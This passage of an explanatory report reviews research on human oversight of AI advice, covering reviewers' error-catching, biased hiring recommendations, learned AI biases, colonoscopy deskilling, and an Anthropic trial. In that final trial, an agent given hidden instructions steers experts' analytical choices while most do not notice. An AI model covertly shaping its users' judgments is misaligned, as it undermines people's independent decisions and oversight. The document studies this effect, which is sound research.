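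Moehring describes two mistakes behind this result. Radiologists gave the model's assessment less weight than its accuracy warranted, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later study of how people respond to AI recommendations, also lists the first mistake among the experiment's findings.

Suppose one in five patients of a certain kind has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. This raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent. The model's estimate is also 43 per cent, based on the same shadow. If the radiologist treats that estimate as new evidence, they will multiply the odds by three again, to 9 to 4, and conclude that the probability is 69 per cent. But the estimate adds no new evidence,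 so the right answer is still 43 per cent. A doctor could end up treating a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia because the radiologist counted the same shadow twice.

In another of Moehring's studies, people checking whether statements were true sometimes overruled a model that gave a statement a 95 per cent chance of being true. They did worse than the model alone on its most confident cases, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. Telling every reviewer to be more sceptical of AI would therefore help the participants in the heart-sound study but harm people like these fact-checkers.

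### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that predicted whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

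The county later discovered a fault that had set some of the scores' inputs to zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. The workers' decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before, so they had not simply ignored it. But they often departed from its scores when those were wrong.

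Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The workers seem to have spotted real risk, because when social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

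Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They showed some ability to recognise mandatory labels given by mistake, but still investigated 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory label. Below the highest range of scores, workers showed no clear tendency to investigate less often when a score was too high.

These workers were well placed to catch this particular fault. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could still see the correct records in the county's data system. They had also made such decisions for years without a score, so they knew how to read those records. New staff who had always worked with the tool might do less well. Even the experienced workers might not notice a bias in the records themselves, because their own view of a family depends partly on those records. Also, many of the errors were mild, and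 the study looked back at ordinary cases instead of assigning errors at random.

College advisers also appear to use knowledge that an algorithm lacks. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Schechtman and colleagues of a randomised trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers had plausibly used such knowledge to choose the right students in about two-thirds of their interventions. The finding supports the claim that people can add to a prediction, but it doesn't measure how much wrong advice the advisers caught.

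Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different records of past admissions. The models were about equally accurate, but they scored 73 per cent of applicants differently on a scale from 1 to 10. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

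Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the score had strongly anchored officers' judgments, a higher one should have helped applicants much more. Officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material to consider, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus, not as a recommendation.

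Lee and colleagues caution that their result does not show that the officers were providing effective oversight. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. An advantage of 1.1 points would raise a 4 per cent chance of admission by more than a quarter, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that applicants would care about. It also compared two equally defensible scores rather than a right one and a wrong one. The officers may have paid little attention to any score, or used the scores but disregarded small differences.

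### What separates success from failure

Adding a person to a good model has usually not improved performance in experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI was more accurate. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so on many tasks the AI is now more accurate than its reviewers. These results are averages, so they may not hold in every reviewer's circumstances.

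Independent information seems to matter most for catching wrong advice. Participants in the heart-sound study had well-founded opinions of their own, but based them on the same recording the model used. When they disagreed with the model, they had only their own hearing to weigh against its supposed 96 per cent accuracy. By contrast, a hotline worker who has heard a caller describe an injury has a specific reason to think a low score is wrong.

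Reviewers also catch wrong advice more easily when the case itself is easier. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of liver cancer, pathologists working alone were right on 92 per cent of the more straightforward cases and 76 per cent of the hard ones. When the model gave wrong advice, their accuracy was 65 per cent on the straightforward cases and 31 per cent on the hard ones. The advice may not explain the whole drop, because the cases the model got wrong may have been unusually difficult for people too. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are least able to catch errors in hard cases, where they most need help.

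Feedback lets reviewers learn when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analyses the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and finds that most neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants the outcomes. Humans and AI together tended to do better in studies that gave this feedback. AI explanations were associated with better results than either could achieve alone when participants also got feedback, and with worse results when they did not. People may need to see outcomes before they can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. However, these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

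Few workplaces provide such clear feedback, and reviewers' habits can change without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and the rejection rate is consistent with both explanations. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but deaths are a crude measure of whether radiologists missed the tool's errors.

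Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Lack of time can make people rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a ten-second countdown in half of the trials, and in those trials the experts moved further towards the model's estimates. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But in those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. This difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases, and a countdown does not closely simulate a long day with too many files.

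Reviewers need authority to act on what they notice, but formal rules are a poor guide to how often they use it. In Allegheny County, closing a case with a mandatory label required a supervisor's approval, yet workers still declined to investigate about a third of such cases. Prison staff in Catalonia can confirm or change the result of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending, by pressing a button. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time. If the tool were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, staff who changed 3.2 per cent of its results would correct only 16 per cent of its errors, even if every change was right.

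## Whether biased advice changes the people who use it

Reviewers who miss a model's errors may also start making the same errors on their own. Suppose a hospital's software regularly overlooks small tumours behind the collarbone. A radiologist may pass a scan with such a tumour because the software did not flag it. After some months, the radiologist may overlook these tumours even when the software is off, having come to treat that part of the scan as safe. After several years, the radiologist may find fewer tumours of any kind when working alone, for lack of practice.

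Biased advice can therefore affect a person's current decision, their later judgment without the advice, and their skill. Even an accurate model can reduce skill by leaving people out of practice. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect compares people who lose a model with people who never had it, so it would capture both a learned error and a general loss of skill. To tell the two apart, researchers have to check whether people who lose the model repeat its particular mistakes or make more mistakes of every kind.

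### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased model

In 2019, Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen published a bail experiment that raised the question of how advice interacts with people's own prejudices. People recruited online estimated the risk posed by real defendants, with or without a risk score. Using the score led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. But the participants were members of the public, and professionals might respond differently.

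The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, later tested professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Participants made 12 choices each, always between two applicants for a job or a loan.

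The applicants were 528 members of the public whose performance the researchers already knew. To simulate work, they had added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they had received a loan worth about €4.30 that tripled in value, and then decided how much to send back. The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and were paid according to how well an applicant they chose had performed.

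About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw grades from one of two models. The "fair" model ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" model used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair model, and they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic one. The advice had these effects even though they often went against it. When a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, despite the warning.

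Most participants would have earned more by following either model every time, so they had a financial reason to discriminate when using the generic model. Interviews and workshops with 13 of them suggest that employers create similar pressures. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a model. Thirteen volunteers can't represent two professions, but their answers show why the EDPS wants reviewers to have "fitting intentions" as well as knowledge and authority.

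People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants to interview for one of 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Two applicants were white men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. These four were equally qualified, and their names and memberships of student societies indicated their race. The fifth applicant was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In each remaining trial, the participant had therefore chosen either both white applicants and one of the non-white applicants, or one white applicant and both non-white applicants.

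Participants first chose without advice, then saw simulated AI recommendations with no racial preference, a moderate preference or a severe one, in random order. The moderate preference copied the bias the researchers had measured in three real language models.

For high-status jobs, 49 per cent of participants chose mostly white applicants when they had no advice. This rose to 75 per cent when the recommendations moderately favoured white applicants and 90 per cent when they severely favoured them. When the recommendations favoured the other group, it fell to 25 per cent with moderate bias and 9 per cent with severe bias. Participants' choices almost exactly matched the AI's when it moderately favoured white applicants. The AI favoured them 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

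These shifts are large enough to matter in law. If 75 per cent of managers interview both white applicants and 25 per cent interview only one, each white applicant has an 87.5 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others a 62.5 per cent chance. The lower rate is 71 per cent of the higher, below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. But each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, so nobody could have recognised the pattern. Many real managers have the same difficulty because they fill only a few vacancies a year. However, the experiment probably overstates how closely people follow advice when applicants differ, because its four candidates were equally good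 and participants had little reason to reject a suggestion. The European professionals had a better basis for judging the advice, because their applicants differed and they had stated what they valued before seeing any advice.

The University of Washington also reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants began with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. Hiring experience and knowledge of AI made no clear difference. In an exploratory analysis, severely biased recommendations influenced even some participants who thought the advice was poor.

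### When reviewers overrule a fair model unfairly

A prejudiced person who can overrule a fair model can make the final decisions unfair. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally qualified, and a model recommends 50 from each for interview. A manager who favours group A rejects 5 per cent of the recommended applicants from A and 20 per cent of those from B. The manager also interviews 20 per cent of the applicants from A whom the model didn't recommend, but only 5 per cent of those from B. On average, 57.5 people from A and 42.5 from B get an interview. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *biased overriding*.

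In general, if the model recommends a share *s* of a group, and the reviewer rejects a share *r* of those it recommends and accepts a share *p* of those it turns down, then

final selection rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*p*

The table applies this formula to a fair model and a biased one:

| Recommended from A and B | Reviewer | Interviewed from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Favours A | 57.5 and 42.5 |
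| 60 and 40 | Favours A | 65 and 35 |
| 60 and 40 | Overrules 10% of all advice, regardless of group | 58 and 42 |
| 60 and 40 | Favours B | 50 and 50 |

Case-by-case review can increase discrimination as well as reduce it. A reviewer who overrules advice without regard to group barely reduces the model's bias. A prejudiced reviewer can double the gap between groups if the prejudice matches the model's, or eliminate it if the prejudice runs the other way.

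An institution could easily miss bias in a manager's overrides if it only counts them. In the example with the fair model, the manager overrules 12.5 decisions in each group, so the count would show no difference between the groups. To detect the bias, auditors have to count the overrides that help applicants separately from those that harm them.

In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people who said they preferred men or Germans tended to choose them, and these preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions, with or without a model. The researchers had worried that a fair grade would give prejudiced people a reliable baseline to adjust and so help them discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this.

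The result reflects less badly on human review than the researchers' conclusion, which stresses that people overrode the fair model to suit their preferences. Letting people overrule the model did lead to more discrimination than letting it decide alone. But people with the fair model discriminated no more than those who decided without a model, and they discriminated less on gender. If the law or public opinion rules out letting the model decide alone, giving reviewers a fair model is still an improvement over giving them none.

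The Joint Research Centre's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. This would subject reviewers' overrides to oversight too, as Green proposed.

### Repeating a model's errors after it has gone

People can carry a model's bias into decisions they make without the model. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 pictures, but was wrong about all ten with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones.

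In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten pictures, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. The AI was less accurate than the unaided participants, who classified almost every picture correctly.

In the second experiment, 199 people recruited online did the same task and then classified 25 more pictures without advice. The group with the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the critical pictures while they had its advice and 18 per cent afterwards. People who never had the AI misclassified 6 per cent in the first part and 5 per cent in the second. In a third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37 to 33 per cent after the AI was removed.

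The third experiment also tested whether working alone first would protect people. Participants who started without the AI misclassified 7 per cent of the critical pictures, but 37 per cent once they had its advice. Although they had shown that they could do the task, they followed the AI as much as people who had used it from the start.

People made few mistakes on other kinds of picture, which suggests that their lasting errors came from learning the AI's specific error, rather than from having stopped looking carefully and needing time to start again. Their answers to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer, also suggest this. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 58 per cent of these pictures in line with its bias, compared with 43 per cent for those who had not.

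Most people who learned the AI's error could have recognised it. In the second experiment, 58 per cent of those with the AI reported noticing its mistakes, as did about 81 per cent of participants in the third. However, the disease was invented, so some may reasonably have concluded that the AI was applying an exception to the rule. The unaided phase also came straight after the advice, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would last until the next day. A doctor with years of training might be harder to mislead, or might still learn subtler errors.

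### A slight bias that grows

A model can also exaggerate a bias it learned from people and pass the stronger bias back to them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

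The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose 53 per cent of the answers in the training data are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones. A model that answers "sad" 53 per cent of the time will match only 50.2 per cent of the answers, while a model that always answers "sad" will match 53 per cent. Training therefore favours always answering "sad". When the researchers used random answers with this slight imbalance, their classifier did that. When they used correct answers and switched only 3 per cent of them, its bias was no larger than the bias in the data.

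Consistency made Goldberg's models more accurate than the psychologists they copied. The face classifier was consistent too, but it had to choose between two answers, so a slight imbalance among uncertain cases pushed many of them toward the same answer. A model that copies people can therefore be less noisy than they are but more biased.

Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Before using the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. As they used it, their first answers gradually became more biased, rising from 50.7 per cent "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last. Averaged over all the blocks, the increase was 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect.

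Participants gave these answers before seeing the advice on that set of faces, so they can't have been copying it. This is a problem for cognitive forcing, because making people commit to a judgment first may protect that judgment but doesn't stop the advice from influencing the next one.

When participants saw answers that they knew came from other people, their bias did not grow. They changed their own answers after 11 per cent of disagreements with people, compared with 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI. To find out why, the researchers switched the labels. Participants became somewhat more biased when they saw the AI's answers labelled as human, and also when they saw human answers labelled as AI. Both the content of the advice and the belief that it came from an AI therefore contributed to the effect.

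In a second experiment, the researchers used the same method to test good advice. Participants judged what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going from left to right. Three simple algorithms advised them. One was always right, one overstated the figure by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made random errors as large on average as the biased algorithm's.

Participants' own estimates improved after they worked with the accurate algorithm, and their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The biased algorithm moved their estimates about two points to the right. Both effects were small (about 0.3 standard deviations), but they were larger when new groups of 50 people used a single algorithm for longer. The accurate algorithm then improved accuracy by 3.6 points, and the biased one shifted estimates by five. The algorithm with random errors caused no significant change in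 accuracy or bias. People seem to learn consistent errors more easily than random ones, because random errors have no pattern to learn.

Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. Asking reviewers whether a model has changed their judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

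A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers requested pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After participants briefly viewed these pictures, the share who picked a white man from six photographs as the probable financial manager rose from 32 to 38 per cent. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such change. The task had no right answer, but the result shows that people can absorb a stereotype from AI output without receiving any advice.

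Glickman and Sharot replicated several of these findings with new participants, but did not test how long the effects last. Vicente and Matute found similar effects with a different task, which makes it less likely that either result was due to chance. Evidence from workplaces is scarcer. Kwong and colleagues report in a case study that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

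### Whether a warning protects people

The simplest precaution is to tell people that the model makes mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in three more experiments with the invented disease. In the first, some of the 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 per cent were correct. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning was only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

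| Experiment | What participants read | Errors on critical pictures, with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

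In all three experiments, people who had read about the AI's mistakes made fewer errors after it was removed, by 9 to 14 percentage points. The warning helped less consistently while the AI was present. In the third experiment, warned participants still made eight times as many errors as people without the AI, and did not do significantly better than unwarned participants.

The third experiment's evidence that warnings reduce the lasting bias is also weaker than it first appears. After the AI was gone, unwarned participants made significantly more errors than those who had never had it, while warned participants did not. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. Since the results were in the same direction every time, a warning probably helps somewhat. In the first two experiments, however, it did not significantly reduce people's tendency to apply the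 AI's bias to new, ambiguous pictures.

Stating the error rate as "20 per cent wrong" appeared to work better than "80 per cent correct", but the difference was not significant when the two were compared directly. People who received no accuracy figure followed the AI's errors the most, even though they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, close to the true 17 per cent. To overrule a model, people need to know which cases it gets wrong, and an overall error rate doesn't identify those cases. A warning that described the faulty cases would be more useful, but an institution that could write one could usually repair the model instead.

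Reading a warning about bias can also make people trust a fair model less, according to research by Gaba and colleagues that Vicente and Matute cite. A warning on every system could therefore make people reject good advice along with bad.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that may become cancer. A standard measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a common type of these growths. A higher rate means fewer later cancers. Several Polish centres introduced software that points out suspected growths during the examination, and Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well their doctors performed without it.

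*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a comparison of 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate of the 19 doctors, all experienced, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other recorded differences.

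The result is worrying, but the study was observational. After the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to have access to the software or not, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or the workload could explain some or all of the fall. The drop was larger in centres with higher initial detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Skilled doctors may have had more to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average on their own.

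A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed doctors for longer and found no loss of skill. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics, before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. The Polish study used a related but different measure.

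| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once they stopped using it, their detection rate no longer differed significantly from the original rate, after adjustment for differences between patients. So they had not measurably gained or lost skill from using the software. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

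With so few doctors, the study can't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, but just excludes a proportional drop as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors early in their careers might also normally improve over the study's many months, so a stable rate could hide some loss of skill. Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no comparison group that never used the software. It makes a large, general loss of skill less likely, but settling the matter would require a trial that randomly assigns doctors, as Wang and Baiocchi propose.

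### When a model corrects its users

People seem to learn from good and bad models in much the same way, so whether a model corrects them depends on how its bias compares with theirs. Suppose a person's estimates are off by *b* on average and a model's by *m*, and the person gradually takes on a share *k* of the difference. The person's new bias is then

*b* + *k*(*m* − *b*)

If a caseworker overestimates the risk of fraud by ten percentage points and a model overestimates it by four, moving halfway toward the model's estimate reduces the caseworker's bias to seven points. The caseworker becomes less biased even though the model is biased. A colleague who started with no bias and also moved halfway would overestimate the risk by two points. If the model instead underestimated the risk by four points, the first caseworker's bias would shrink to three points, because the two biases partly cancel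 out.

Evaluators have to compare the model's bias with its users' bias separately for each kind of case. A model may be less biased than its users on most cases but more biased on one type, and users can learn that error from it while improving elsewhere. The model's average accuracy will not show this. For example, an employer could hire better staff overall with a model's help while its managers learn from the model to undervalue applicants who took a career break.

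Feedback on outcomes can stop people from learning a model's errors, but it often covers only some of their decisions. A laboratory can tell a doctor whether a growth they removed was dangerous, but nobody can immediately tell them about the dangerous growths they missed. Similarly, a judge can't observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released, a problem known as selective labels, and so has little reason to doubt a model that encourages needless detention.

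People who used a faulty model may therefore keep some of its bias after it is withdrawn. Before an institution relies on their unaided judgment, or trains a replacement model on their decisions, it should test them on the kinds of cases the old model got wrong.

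## Advice from language models where no answer is provably right

Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with known correct answers, so researchers could count how often participants overturned wrong advice. But many important decisions have no provably right answer. If a ministry asks whether a training scheme works, for example, competent analysts can disagree about what to measure and whom to compare. Nobody can then sort the advice into right and wrong, so the override rates *c* and *u* are undefined.

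People often ask language models and agents questions that have no provably right answer. A judge can compare a risk score with the case file and form a separate view, but a reviewer whose reasons and figures come from the same system as the advice may have little else to go on.

Researchers can still measure whether the reviewer's judgment is independent. They randomly vary which of two defensible options, A or B, the adviser favours, and calculate

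influence = P(chooses A | adviser favours A) − P(chooses A | adviser favours B)

A value of 0 means that the adviser's preference made no difference, and a value of 1 means that it determined the decision. A reviewer who ignores all advice would also score 0, so 0 isn't the ideal. But a value near 1 means that the reviewer's approval adds almost nothing to the adviser's opinion. The college admissions experiment used a similar method, randomly showing officers one of two equally accurate scores.

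### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that people usually assume an expert working with an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, published a randomised trial of this assumption in October 2026. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Each spent about an hour on an analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data work.

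The participants advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a consulting service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or closing it. The board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026). Farms had volunteered for the service, and better-run farms may have been more likely to sign up, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead.

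The analysis involved four choices before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | Options | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether a farm that grows more by spending more counts as more productive |
| Comparison | Adjust for differences in levels, or compare changes over time | How to allow for differences between farms that joined and farms that did not |
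| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms | Whether the estimate describes everyone or those who chose the service |
| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm | Whether large farms count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service, or close it | The policy itself |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

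On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's support made an option 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen, giving an influence measure of 0.72. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent when it agreed. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could have missed moderate differences.

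The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its support made a recommendation 17 points more likely, but this effect was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The researchers also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (*p* = 0.110).

By then, however, the earlier choices had shaped the estimate. Suppose the service raises a farm's yield by 5 per cent and its operating costs by 4 per cent. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a gain of 5 per cent and recommends extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a gain of about 1 per cent and recommends closing it. The agent can produce either recommendation by winning the argument over which measure to use.

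An exploratory analysis suggests that this happened. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who looked for the agent's influence only at the final step would therefore miss most of it.

The participants' own explanations would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, even though participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six participants guessed the study was about AI's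 influence, but none suspected that the agent's opinions had been assigned.

### Fewer mistakes, but less independence

By ordinary standards, people who used the agent did better work. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The coin flips don't make this comparison reliable, because it depends on how similar the two groups were. Still, a difference that large probably reflects a real benefit.

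The agent thus appears to have corrected mistakes that any expert would recognise, and also to have settled choices on which experts can disagree. An organisation that checked its analysts' work only for mistakes would notice the improvement but miss any effect the agent had on those choices.

Other evidence suggests that delegating can also increase mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

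Expertise helps people find invalid work, but it may not help them notice that an AI agent has steered them towards one of two valid methods. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that recognising a bad suggestion is a different skill from recognising a change in one's own view of a problem. In one of his examples, which predates language models, estate agents and students valued a property after seeing a listing price that researchers had manipulated. The price anchored both groups equally strongly. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features.

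### How an ordinary agent behaves

The hidden instructions probably made the agent more partisan than usual. In ordinary use, Claude Code often lets the user choose between approaches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that offering such a choice was the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own, accounting for 35 per cent of those stops. Claude classified the reasons, and most sessions involved software engineering rather than policy analysis.

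But an agent without instructions isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran the farming task with an unmodified agent, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs, according to KIberblick. Coin flips would have produced any particular set of five about 3 per cent of the time.

If many analysts used this agent and independently followed it 86 per cent of the time on each of the four analytical decisions, about 55 per cent of them (0.86⁴) would choose the same combination of methods, compared with 6 per cent if they chose at random. The true figure would be lower if ordinary agents argue less insistently than this one. Even so, a ministry that commissioned five separate analyses could mistake one model's tendencies for agreement among five experts, a form of algorithmic monoculture that can occur even when a person is in charge of each analysis.

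Uniformity could be useful if people's answers differ because of their politics. In earlier research, many teams of social scientists analysed the same data on immigration and support for social policy, and a reanalysis found that the researchers' attitudes to immigration were a major reason their results differed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents an anti-immigration belief in their instructions. Their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and the agents did not make the methodological choices through which such beliefs had affected the human researchers' results.

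An agent that isn't swayed by its user's politics could correct motivated reasoning. But readers can also see from the spread of results among human teams how much the answer depends on debatable choices. If every team uses an agent with the same defaults, their results will vary less even though the answer is just as uncertain.

The Anthropic trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The late registration could affect the borderline results but is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect.

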